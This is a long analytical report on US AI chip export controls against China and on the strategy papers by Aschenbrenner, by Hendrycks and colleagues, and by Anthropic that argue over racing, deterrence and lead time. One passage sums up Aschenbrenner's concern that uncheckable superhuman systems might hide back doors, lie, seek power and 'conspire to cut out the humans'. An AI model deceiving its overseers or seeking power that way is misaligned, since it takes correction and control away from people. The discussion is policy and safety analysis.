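Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies published *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* within days of the rules. According to his analysis, a chip needed a license if it performed at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition singled out chips built to work together in data centers, so China could still buy the ones in game consoles. Nvidia responded by modifying its best chips for Chinese buyers, and the Commerce Department banned the modified versions a year later.

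The equipment rules covered Chinese factories making advanced memory or logic chips, which perform calculations, at 16 or 14 nm and below. Americans needed a license to help those factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) also lists limits on supplying Chinese supercomputers and on exporting parts that China could use to build its own chipmaking machines. Some restrictions applied to foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, under which Washington claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology.

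| | Khan and Flynn's advice, 2020 | The October 2022 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Sell for peaceful commercial use, refuse the military and surveillance agencies | License for every buyer in China, with most applications presumed denied |
| Chipmaking equipment | Refuse machines able to make chips at 45 nm or below | Refuse Chinese-owned factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, or advanced memory |
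| Allies | United States, Japan and the Netherlands act together | United States acts first, and the other two agree in January 2023 |
| Goal | Keep China dependent on imported chips | Keep "as large of a lead as possible" |

The last phrase is from a speech that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave in September 2022. The chip restrictions went much further than the 2020 advice, because a Chinese bank or hospital now faced the same presumption of denial as the army. The equipment restrictions did not go as far as the advice, and American toolmakers also continued to do a good deal of business in China, according to a person close to the negotiations who spoke to The Wire China. Nobody has tested the 0.2% estimate, because no government has imposed the controls it assumes.

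The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave three official reasons for the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said China was using advanced computing to modernize its military, to design weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons, and to watch its own citizens "without regard for basic human rights". BIS described AI throughout as strengthening the Chinese state, and its reasons did not include the possibility that AI might endanger its owner. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, gave much the same explanation in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (2026), saying that AI would drive future military operations and that the aim was to keep the American advantage there.

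Export law has a procedure for newly important technologies that lets the public comment before a rule takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security set it aside because of "the urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions" and invited comments afterwards. This is a small, clear example of the exceptional measures that securitization theorists describe. The urgency is a little hard to believe, though, because the first set of controls had been ready since late 2021.

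### Why officials went so far

Much of the October policy would probably have happened without CSET. The first Trump administration put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on a trade blacklist in 2019. When Huawei got around that, the administration used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from supplying it. It also blacklisted SMIC and pressed the Dutch government to block ASML's most advanced machines. Khan and Flynn praised that effort, already under way, in their paper. McGuire told The Wire China that Trump officials had shown "we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off". The Pentagon and Republicans in Congress also wanted action.

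This history explains the equipment controls better than the ban on selling chips to commercial buyers. Earlier policy had tried to restrict only military buyers. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university. According to CSIS, the university got them through shell companies and kept building leading supercomputers with them. Allen says the Biden administration widened the ban because China's government was deliberately merging the military and civilian sectors, and the administration had given up on telling their buyers apart. If he is right, someone who shared Khan and Flynn's goals could have rejected their advice on chips solely because nobody could enforce it.

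Officials also believed that AI was about to matter much more. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the NSC team assumed that AI's abilities would keep rising with computing power, so a small restriction early on would have a large effect later. They also worried about old chips. If each generation doubles performance, a buyer two generations behind can match one new chip with four old ones. This costs more and uses more electricity, but it does not prevent a large training run. Staying two generations ahead, the traditional aim, would then protect very little.

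A fixed limit on chip performance becomes more restrictive each year. If the limit started at the level of the best chips and their performance doubled every two years, the best chip China could legally buy would have a quarter of the leading chip's performance after four years and a thirty-second after ten.

It is hard to be sure when officials came to believe this. Most of the testimony dates from after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and everyone involved looks better for having seen the boom coming. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace writes of a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, but the people it interviewed had by then watched the race start. Two pieces of evidence are older. Buchanan had argued in *Foreign Affairs*, before joining the government, that computing power mattered more than data. And in October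 2022 Allen was already writing that the administration "believes the hype" about AI. These show that officials took computing power very seriously at the time, but not that anyone expected human-level AI soon.

In a public conversation transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Allen later asked Buchanan whether the newest and most general AI models had been on officials' minds. Allen noted that officials must put legally sufficient reasons in a rule but need not list every reason they had. Buchanan declined to speak for colleagues, said that the facts about China's military were "kind of all you need", and then said that Buchanan personally had had no doubt about the importance of such models for national security. So at least one CSET alumnus had a broader reason than the ones BIS published, but it still concerned national power.

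The CSET group seems to have contributed the plan and the confidence to carry it out. Allen called CSET and the national security commission the two most influential outside institutions on the question, and a former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". AI safety researchers had also taken the effects of growing computing power seriously before most of Washington did, and CSET may have passed on that belief without the fear, since people who think AI will soon be very powerful can conclude that it must be made safe or that America must have it first.

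The same officials also worked on AI safety at home. Buchanan told CSIS that the same people wrote the administration's main AI documents, including the 2023 executive order and the later national security memorandum, and argued that developing AI carefully also speeds it up. But Buchanan also stressed that the government's new AI Safety Institute could not bind anyone and that testing was voluntary. Chinese companies faced a near-ban on chips, while American companies had to report large training runs and were invited to have their models tested. If the officials from CSET were making a national-security case out of a safety concern, the strictest limits that resulted applied to China.

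### The charge that longtermists did it

The socialist magazine Jacobin published the strongest public case that AI safety advocates were behind the rules. In *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (May 2023), Jacob Davis wrote that public documents showed longtermists had been "key players" in the decision. Longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, has many followers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. Davis went further in February 2024, writing in *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* that the rules gave every sign that CSET had carefully directed them.

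Much of Davis's evidence is sound. Davis listed the CSET papers, Matheny's earlier work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the government jobs Matheny and Khan took. Matheny had called human survival about as important a topic as there is, and in September 2020 he urged a House committee to back joint controls on chipmaking equipment. Davis also quoted Khan's Senate testimony of March 2021, which called both for controls so that democracies would lead in chips and for work with China to "avoid races to the bottom". Davis found this combination paradoxical, but it could equally reflect the safety rationale, since safety advocates fear a race in which everyone cuts corners.

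"Carefully directed" is an overstatement, however. CSET's alumni needed the support of Sullivan, the Pentagon and the president, and they spent much of a year fighting other departments. The final rules also contradicted CSET's advice on commercial chips. And working at CSET doesn't make someone a longtermist. Several effective altruists who answered Davis online objected to the label, especially for Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief who chaired the national security commission. Others replied that the results mattered more than the label, and that if people acting on fears about AI keep speeding up a race, the movement should count that against itself.

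The critics also disputed Davis's claim that the controls had upset markets and supply chains. One pointed out that chip factories had spare capacity at the time because demand was weak. The same critic agreed that CSET had contributed a great deal to the rules, and was also worried by the increased tension with China. In this critic's view, whether CSET's contribution was good depends on how dangerous one thinks advanced AI is.

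Effective altruists had a sharper argument in late 2024, after a commission advising Congress on China called for a crash program to build artificial general intelligence. Some remembered CSET as a calming influence. Its early research had shown that China was further behind in AI than many in Washington believed, and its researchers had published this partly because they thought exaggerated fears would feed an arms race. Others answered that the export controls were nearly as hawkish as a policy could be and were meant to beat China. Those in the middle argued that the controls at least slowed China without speeding up American AI.

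CSET's chip papers were moderate about how to use American power over chips but ambitious about keeping it. Khan warned about retaliation in 2019, wanted most chip sales to continue, and was willing to bargain controls away. But Khan and Flynn also promised that equipment controls would end "China's hope of competing in advanced chip production for the foreseeable future", which a Chinese official would be unlikely to find reassuring. Once CSET's researchers were in government, the moderate part was easier to drop because it relied on distinctions between buyers that licensing officers couldn't enforce.

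### Did the concern drift toward China?

In Paul Triolo's account, a general worry about the misuse of AI turned into a policy aimed at China. He is right that CSET alumni helped write the rules, but he probably dates the shift too late. CSET's chip papers were about China from the first page of the first one, which came out three years before the rules and more than four years before Sastry and colleagues published their general case for governing compute. Khan and Flynn were already worried specifically about misuse by the Chinese state. If the focus did shift, it happened earlier, when people such as Flynn moved from an Oxford center that studied AI governance to a Washington center that studied security and technology.

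Between 2020 and October 2022, the United States went from treating the Chinese army, the surveillance agencies and companies close to them as dangerous buyers to treating anyone in China who wanted a data center full of the best chips that way. One former official told the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that the administration went on to build something like "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers". By January 2025, the diffusion rule had extended it to chip sales worldwide. Nuclear nonproliferation assumes that the bomb is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, which is close to the safety rationale for chip controls, but the officials who borrowed the comparison wanted the supercomputers in trusted countries, with American companies running them.

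## Two strategy papers on superintelligence and national security

CSET's researchers wrote about AI as a tool that a hostile government might use well. Two later papers on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, also raise the fear that nobody will be able to control it. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) concluded that the United States has to win the race to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected each superpower to sabotage the other's effort before either could win.

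Each paper has an author who worked in AI safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than their makers. By the time Axios summarized his 165-page essay in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which issued the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Eric Schmidt had chaired the national security commission, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data.

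### Win first, then make it safe

Aschenbrenner estimated that developers were roughly tripling the compute behind the best models each year and gaining as much again from better algorithms. Together these increase effective compute about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years, and he expected an even larger gain, about 100,000-fold, by the end of 2027. So he thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies would then work on AI itself and might fit a decade of progress into a year, which is called an intelligence explosion. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, objected that this timetable rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

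The next premise is that a short lead would decide any war. Aschenbrenner compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American lead over Iraq in 1991. In that war, a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He expected the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, for instance because better sensors could find the quietest submarines. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a lead large enough for "complete world domination" a decisive strategic advantage. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, people who favor racing tend to avoid Bostrom's term and speak of military superiority.

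Aschenbrenner also thought China could catch up despite chip controls, which he praised as "prescient." He guessed that the controls only about tripled the cost of compute for Chinese developers, while the algorithms that American companies failed to protect could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. His own figures suggest that China could afford even the higher cost. Manufacturing accounts for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips for at most 60% of the cost of a data center, so manufacturing is under 12% of the total and tripling it would add less than a quarter. This assumes that Chinese factories can make enough chips, which he called a critical open question.

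His main remedies were therefore for AI companies to protect their model weights and algorithms as closely as nuclear secrets, and to build the largest data centers in the United States and secure them like military bases. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge into a government effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

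Loss of control matters in this argument. Developers train current models partly by having people rate the answers. Aschenbrenner pointed out that if a superhuman system writes a million lines of code in a language it invented, no rater can tell whether the code hides a back door. Systems that nobody can check might learn to lie or seek power, and eventually "conspire to cut out the humans." But he thought the problem was solvable and probably not the biggest danger. He worried more about new weapons, destructive wars and dictatorships that could last forever.

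He connected the two fears by arguing that a larger American lead gives American developers time to slow down and work on safety. We can call this the lead-time argument. Developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check whether they can trust their systems. If they were two years ahead of China, they would still be 18 months ahead afterward. With only a two-month lead, they would end up four months behind, so they probably wouldn't stop. On this view, a safety advocate should want the Texas training run to go ahead quickly.

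Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because he thought a few months' head start on superintelligence might be decisive. He compared the problem to nuclear disarmament. When the superpowers cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more gained little. If both had gone down to zero, a country that cheated by building a few bombs could have dominated the other. He thought superintelligence resembled the second case. He proposed offering China a deal once it had clearly lost. The United States would share the peaceful benefits and leave China's government alone, and China would accept safety rules and not build its own superintelligence.

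### Sabotage, chip tracking and competition

Aschenbrenner conceded in a footnote that a state falling behind would have "a big incentive" to disable its rival's data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues based a strategy on that incentive and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

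If the United States put its best researchers and chips into a crash program to build superintelligence, China would have reason to stop it, at first with covert cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with missiles. Success would leave China at America's mercy, and if the Americans lost control of what they built, China would suffer with everyone else. American leaders who expect such attacks have less reason to start a program, and the same is true of Chinese leaders. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that this standoff, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already exists between the AI superpowers, and they opposed an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because of it.

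The deterrent has to be very reliable, though. Let V be the value of winning, C the cost of the program, and s the chance that sabotage stops it. Ignoring all other factors, a government gains on average from racing if (1 − s) × V is greater than C. If winning is worth 100 times the cost, sabotage must work more than 99% of the time to remove the incentive to race. A defender of MAIM could reply that racing also risks war, and that a superintelligence nobody controls has no value to the winner. That reply is convincing only if leaders take loss of control seriously, so MAIM depends partly on the safety rationale.

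*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race because it would slow both sides, but expects it to delay advanced AI rather than stop it for good. It also warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation, because if companies learned to protect their projects against cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. MAIM conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan to harden American data centers, because each security improvement would leave China with fewer options short of war.

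The second part of the strategy is nonproliferation, which here means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Hendrycks and colleagues compared advanced chips to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Governments keep account of fissile material and could do something similar for chips by licensing sales, recording who holds them and checking that they stay where they should. The comparison works for production, since both are physical and few factories make them, but it works less well after chips are sold, because ordinary businesses use them by the million and a stolen model can run on a handful. The paper therefore also recommends guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models themselves.

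Such a chip register would still make sense if China were no longer a competitor, and China might want one too, since it has no interest in arming terrorists. The third part, competitiveness, is more conventional. States should strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, and the United States should make more of its own chips, because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply. This part is hard to reconcile with deterrence, because a huge commercial data center looks from outside much like one built for an attempt at superintelligence, and a rival has to guess which it is before deciding whether to attack.

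| | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threat | China reaches superintelligence first, perhaps by theft | Any state bids for sole control of superintelligence, or terrorists get dangerous AI |
| Who needs protection | The United States and the "free world" | States in general, which keep one another in check |
| Chips and data centers | Build in the United States and guard like military bases | Track the chips, and expect rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance |
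| Loss of control | A technical problem that a long lead gives time to solve | A danger to every state, and a reason to stop a reckless project |
| China's role | Accepts American terms after losing | A rival to deter, and a possible partner against terrorists |

### Whose survival?

Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim, that the government would take over whether anyone liked it or not, was "not normative, but descriptive". Gideon Futerman replied that summer that the essay was performative, meaning it helped create the situation it described. He followed Sears's argument that states fail to deal with dangers to humanity when they see one another as the danger. In Futerman's reading, Aschenbrenner presented the United States as the thing to protect and China as the threat, so any official he persuaded would try to get ahead of China instead of trying to make AI safe.

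The escalation objection is that arguing from rivalry with China strengthens hawkish policy and speeds up an AI race. In Futerman's version, officials who believe the nation's survival depends on being first will behave as if they are in a race, even if China is not racing. American officials did this over the supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb program had failed. Futerman added that Aschenbrenner's project would be so expensive that no government would pay for it unless it thought survival was at stake. Without that belief, AGI might be much further away, and each government would give up less by agreeing to pause.

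Futerman supported the reading by counting 31 uses of "national security" against six of "humanity". The introduction and the chapters from lab security onward together contain about 25 uses of the first and four of the second, which fits those totals. Futerman also correctly counted seven uses of "existential". Three are in the phrase "existential race", one describes a challenge to American national security, one describes a struggle with China, and one refers to Covid. Futerman took the seventh as a clear reference to the risk AGI poses to humanity, which is generous, since that sentence is about people using AGI to invent weapons of mass death.

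But the counts also miss Aschenbrenner's uses of "mankind" (at least five) and "self-destruction" (at least eight). Futerman quoted him as saying that what most kept him up at night was the theft of model weights by China or another adversary, and concluded that he did not present the intelligence explosion itself as the threat. But at the end of the chapter on controlling AI, Aschenbrenner wrote that "what really keeps me up at night is the intelligence explosion." He was plainly afraid for humanity. Futerman's reading of Aschenbrenner's proposals is better supported, because nearly all of them protect an American lead, and *The Free World Must Prevail* states that "the United States must win."

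Futerman's best argument is about how the government would use that lead. It has to treat AI as a matter of national survival, with secrecy and wartime urgency, to get the lead, and then relax and let its scientists stop for six months while China catches up, so that the lead can be used for safety. Futerman doubted that a security establishment could change its attitude when the time came, and pointed to the 1940s, when scientists who wanted international control of the bomb lost influence once the military was in charge. Aschenbrenner's essay doesn't explain how the change would happen, beyond the hope that a government chain of command would take the decision seriously.

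Futerman also found a contradiction in Aschenbrenner's argument about war. If superintelligence can defeat nuclear deterrence, and China knows this, then China has reason to strike before the Americans finish, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. Futerman therefore thought agreement more likely than Aschenbrenner did, because both governments might prefer that nobody build superintelligence. They would also start on more equal terms than in 1946, since neither side has it yet. Hendrycks and colleagues make much the same observation but rely on threats to restrain the two sides.

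Futerman's complaint that Aschenbrenner never justified rejecting a pause goes too far. Aschenbrenner did dismiss pauses in one sentence near the end, but his point about the danger of cheating when arms control holds capabilities near zero is a serious argument against treaties. Futerman replies that good surveillance could rule out a secret project, which is plausible if the project needs huge data centers but less so if it relies on better algorithms.

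Some readers agreed with Futerman about the tone. One accepted much of Aschenbrenner's forecast but thought he had written the essay to make its story of an inner circle of people who understand and a government project that cannot be stopped come true. Another replied that these were mostly factual claims, and that anyone who thought them false should say why. A few readers did, including one who doubted that mouse-sized drones could threaten nuclear forces because their batteries would be too small to do much.

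### AGI realism and the trouble with "China"

Aschenbrenner's position, which he called "AGI realism," is that superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up." In early 2025 a student of international relations published a long critique of it. The student first argued that technology rarely decides wars, because most wars are limited. The United States, with an economy nearly 1,200 times the size of Afghanistan's, spent $2.3 trillion there, and the Taliban still won. This doesn't fully answer Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would make victory easy. The student acknowledged that reply but thought nobody should be confident in it.

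The point about dominance is stronger. International relations scholars have debated for decades whether a world with one leading power is stable, and other states often band together against such a power. With a temporary lead in AI, Washington might have to enforce safety rules by military threat, risking the kind of accidents that nearly led to nuclear war several times in the Cold War. Aschenbrenner wrote that the world got through that period with "too much luck", yet his plan relies on a similar kind of power.

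Unlike Futerman, the critic was willing to use security language but wanted people to be more selective about what they call a threat. Arms controllers distinguish battlefield nuclear weapons from those meant to destroy a country, and the critic thought a similar distinction might help with AI. Releasing the weights of dangerous models and building AI into weapons could count as security problems, while AI progress in general would not. The critic also thought export controls were compatible with cooperation, provided that advocates did not present them as part of a contest for supremacy. That condition is awkward because China's government responds to the controls themselves as well as to how advocates present them. The critic was unsure what to do instead and thought it might be too late to change course.

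An earlier complaint was about much smaller matters of wording. In August 2023 the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access", including smuggling, buying chips just under the legal limit and investing in domestic factories. An AI safety researcher wrote to object that "China" here combined the separate actions of smugglers, private companies and the government, and that Nvidia, an American company, had designed the chips that fell just under the limit. The researcher added that Google and Microsoft care more about each other's chip supply than about that of the Chinese company Alibaba. Writing about the two countries as single players, the researcher argued, encouraged a them-versus-us mindset.

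Others replied that governments matter a lot in this industry. Early American chipmakers depended on military and space contracts, and Taiwan's government provided half of TSMC's starting capital. A company also pays taxes in its home country, follows its laws, and might have to serve it in a war. The October 2022 rules had already made the simplification the researcher disliked, by treating every advanced data center in China alike. Nineteen months after the newsletter, its publisher's director co-wrote a strategy whose main actors are states. MAIM makes sense only if each government can find out what its own companies and its rival's are building.

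### Would there be a race anyway?

The obvious defense of both papers is that the US and China would be rivals whatever safety advocates wrote. The dates support this. Washington imposed its sweeping chip controls 20 months before Aschenbrenner's essay and 29 months before Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, and the first Trump administration had acted against Huawei years earlier. If officials will worry about China regardless, advocates may do more good by making their case in terms of that rivalry than by staying silent.

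This defense applies better to the rivalry than to the idea that the race has a finish line. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how three beliefs spread among Biden officials after ChatGPT: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would dominate for good. Combined with the existing story about China, these beliefs implied that the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from getting there first. The third belief is Bostrom's idea, and it came out of the same circles that worried about losing control of AI. China hawks would have wanted chip controls without it, but they might not have thought in terms of a single race that one side wins forever.

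A rivalry does not make Aschenbrenner's project inevitable either. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises, including the military importance of AGI, but disputes his claim that the government must take over the laboratories. His forecast dates of 2027 and 2028 have not yet arrived. Even if the project appears on time, that would not settle the dispute, because Aschenbrenner could say that he predicted it and Futerman could say that Aschenbrenner helped to cause it.

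To tell them apart, we would need evidence from inside government, such as a memo or early draft that cites the essay, or officials who changed their position after reading it. Timing alone proves little. The congressional China commission called for a crash program a few months after the essay, roughly as Aschenbrenner had predicted, but its members could have got the idea from the people he got it from, or from the Manhattan Project itself. Unusual proposals are easier to trace than general ones. Many people wanted to beat China, but few had suggested that AI companies move their researchers into secure government facilities, or that states deter one another by sabotaging data centers. If similar wording turned up in a directive, the case for influence would be much stronger.

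The escalation objection also needs evidence from Beijing. If Futerman is right, American talk of winning will lead China to spend more on AGI and to distrust offers of cooperation. Chinese planning documents that cited such talk would support this claim. But China had already lost access to the best chips before either paper came out, so it would be hard to separate officials' reaction to the talk from their reaction to losing the chips.

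## Anthropic's case for denying advanced chips to China

Anthropic has pressed the lead-time argument on Washington harder than any other AI company, and it also builds the kind of models that worry safety advocates. In 2017, while at OpenAI, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded more like the critics of racing when he gave the warning about a US-China race that Triolo recalls in The Cairo Review.

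By October 2024 he wanted a group of democracies to win that race clearly. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" he proposed that they secure the chip supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use the resulting AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with countries that joined them, until even their rivals preferred the same deal. Four months earlier, Aschenbrenner had suggested a similar bargain with a defeated China.

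The fear behind the 2017 remark persisted. A race is most dangerous when it is close, because each side cuts corners to keep up. Two governments can avoid that by agreeing to go slowly, or one can get so far ahead that it no longer has to match the other's pace. Amodei came to favor the second approach.

### What Anthropic asked for

In a January 2025 Wall Street Journal article, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, asked the incoming administration for strong export controls (Amodei, 2025). Two weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a low reported cost, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed.

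Amodei replied in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" that AI costs fall every year for all developers, who spend the savings on smarter models. He expected AI smarter than almost all people to need millions of chips by 2026 or 2027. Smugglers could move tens of thousands of chips but probably not millions, so the controls would determine whether China had such AI at all. His reasons were mostly military. He thought an American lead might be temporary, but could last if AI helped build better AI.

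Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House, which had asked for ideas for an AI plan, was broader. It called for tighter chip controls, including agreements with countries that host large data centers. It also asked the government to test new models for national-security risks such as help with biological weapons. The tests would apply to American models as well as foreign ones, so this was a safety proposal in national-security language. That June a co-founder, Clark (2025), told a House committee that America must prevail but that winning the race would not be enough. By December Anthropic's head of national security policy was Chhabra, who had helped to design the Biden administration's chip controls. Chhabra (2025) told senators that month that the administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough on chips.

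In January 2026, Amodei compared selling AI chips to China with giving nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. That month he also published a 19,000-word essay, which Semafor summarized as a call for democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. The essay left open how they could do both.

Anthropic came closest to an answer in its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*. The paper set a goal of a 12-to-24-month American lead by 2028 and asked Washington to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centers to Chinese companies, tighten controls on chipmaking tools, deter the copying of American models, and promote exports of American AI. Most of its reasons were about the Chinese Communist Party. For example, Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out repression, and that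 AI could remove that limit. But it also argued that if American and Chinese labs are nearly even, companies will feel pressure to release models without proper safety work, and governments will avoid regulating for fear of falling behind.

In September 2026 Anthropic quit the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that the association had lobbied against three export-control bills that Anthropic supports. Later that month Amodei told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", which Shultz (2026) reported with some irritation in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Amodei has said much the same to senators, television viewers and readers of his long essays, so he seems to sincerely believe that China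 is a threat, rather than to be presenting a safety concern in terms that appeal to hawks.

### The lead-time argument in numbers

The argument has four premises:

1. Export controls lengthen the American lead, because the capability of AI models depends heavily on compute.
2. A longer lead reduces the pressure on American companies and regulators to hurry.
3. American companies will use the extra time for safety work, whether by choice or because the government makes them.
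4. The extra time is long enough for that work to succeed.

Suppose, for illustration, that controls lengthen the American lead from 6 months to 12. If American labs stop completely while Chinese labs continue, the lead shrinks by a month every month, so China would catch up after 6 months in the first case and 12 in the second. But no American government is likely to let the lead fall to zero. If the government insists on keeping a 3-month lead, the pause can last 3 months in the first case and 9 in the second, so doubling the lead triples the pause.

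| Lead at the start | Longest full stop that keeps a 3-month lead | Longest period at half speed that keeps a 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 9 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 24 months | 21 months | 42 months |

Working at half speed gives labs no more extra time than stopping does. With a 12-month lead, American labs could work at half speed for 18 months and make nine months' progress. That would give them nine extra months to study their models, the same as stopping for nine months.

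If the American labs spend the longer lead on more capable models, the controls delay only the second dangerous model. If the American labs were going to build one in January 2028, they still do, and a Chinese lab builds its own in January 2029 instead of July 2028. The controls might even lead the American labs to build theirs sooner, because if Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, the chips it can't sell in China will go to other customers, including American labs.

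In a better version of the argument, the lead never shrinks. If controls slowed Chinese labs to two-thirds of their normal speed, American labs could slow down to match and stay just as far ahead. Over three years both would make two years' progress, and the Americans would gain a year for safety work. This requires the controls to work for all three years and the American labs to slow down.

### How big is the lead?

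In July, Anthropic's Chhabra estimated that American models were on average six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Chhabra thought the lead could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hoped that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two" for work on alignment, which means getting models to do what their makers intend. With a lead of six to nine months, the Americans would be at least three months behind after a one-year stop. A two-year stop would use up even the 24-month lead that Anthropic wants.

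Parrack (2026), of the research group Forethought, argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that measuring the American lead in months understates the advantage. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. The lab's larger share might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match the Chinese lab's pace with about 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

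We can also roughly convert that 3.5-fold advantage into months. Aschenbrenner's estimates imply that compute and algorithms each improve about 3.2-fold a year, or tenfold together. If Chinese labs learned every new algorithm immediately, a 3.5-fold advantage in compute would give a lead of about 6.5 months. If their algorithms lagged as far behind as their compute, the lead would be about 13 months. These results are close to Chhabra's figures with and without distillation, though partly by luck, since the growth rates date from 2024 and the 3.5 is one analyst's estimate. But if algorithms leak immediately, a 13-month lead would require about a 12-fold compute advantage, so keeping algorithms secret may extend the lead as much as far tighter chip controls would.

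### Chinese chips, copied models and open weights

The oldest objection to chip controls, which Treasury officials raised in 2022, is that they push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls, and cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who said that access to American chips would make a "huge" difference.

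In *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Chhabra saw almost no chance of stopping China from becoming self-sufficient in the long run. His colleagues had pointed out that if Anthropic could learn to train models on chips other than Nvidia's, a determined state probably could too. He said the controls were meant to cover the next few years, when he expected AI to become transformative. He suggested that even 60% or 70% confidence in that timeline would justify planning for it.

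The case for denial therefore depends on AI advancing quickly. If the decisive models arrive by 2028, as Anthropic expects, it matters little that China might have excellent chips by 2035. If they take ten years, the controls may lose their effect before they are most needed, and will have given Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Events in 2026 have made the faster schedule more plausible. Amodei wrote in September that AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors.

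Distillation is harder for Anthropic's case to address, because chip controls don't directly stop it. Chhabra said in July that the company was closing accounts used for distillation "on the order of millions of accounts per week". Anthropic argues that Chinese labs need a certain amount of compute to distill effectively, so denying them chips would hamper distillation too. But it also complains that distillation gives them models near the frontier for a fraction of the cost. China's Commerce Ministry responded to similar American accusations in September by saying that many AI companies use the technique, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

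Distillation does help the lead-time argument in one respect, because Chinese labs can only distill models they can use. If American labs held back their best models during a pause, Chinese labs would have less to copy and might slow down too, so the table above may be too pessimistic. Theft is worse for the argument, because a thief doesn't have to wait for a release. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if other countries can steal model weights or algorithms, and thinks the labs are not on track to stop a state from doing so.

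Open weights, which anyone can download and run, create a third problem. Nobody can recall them once they are published, and users can remove the safeguards. In May Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from publishing their best models. But in July the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which ranked above most American models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). With an American lead of six to nine months, a capability that an American lab withholds as too dangerous could be free to download within a year. Amodei said he didn't oppose open models but did oppose selling chips to China. Denying chips makes sense as a response to Kimi K3's successors, since Moonshot needs chips to train them, but it doesn't help with models already released.

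### Fewer developers, but whose?

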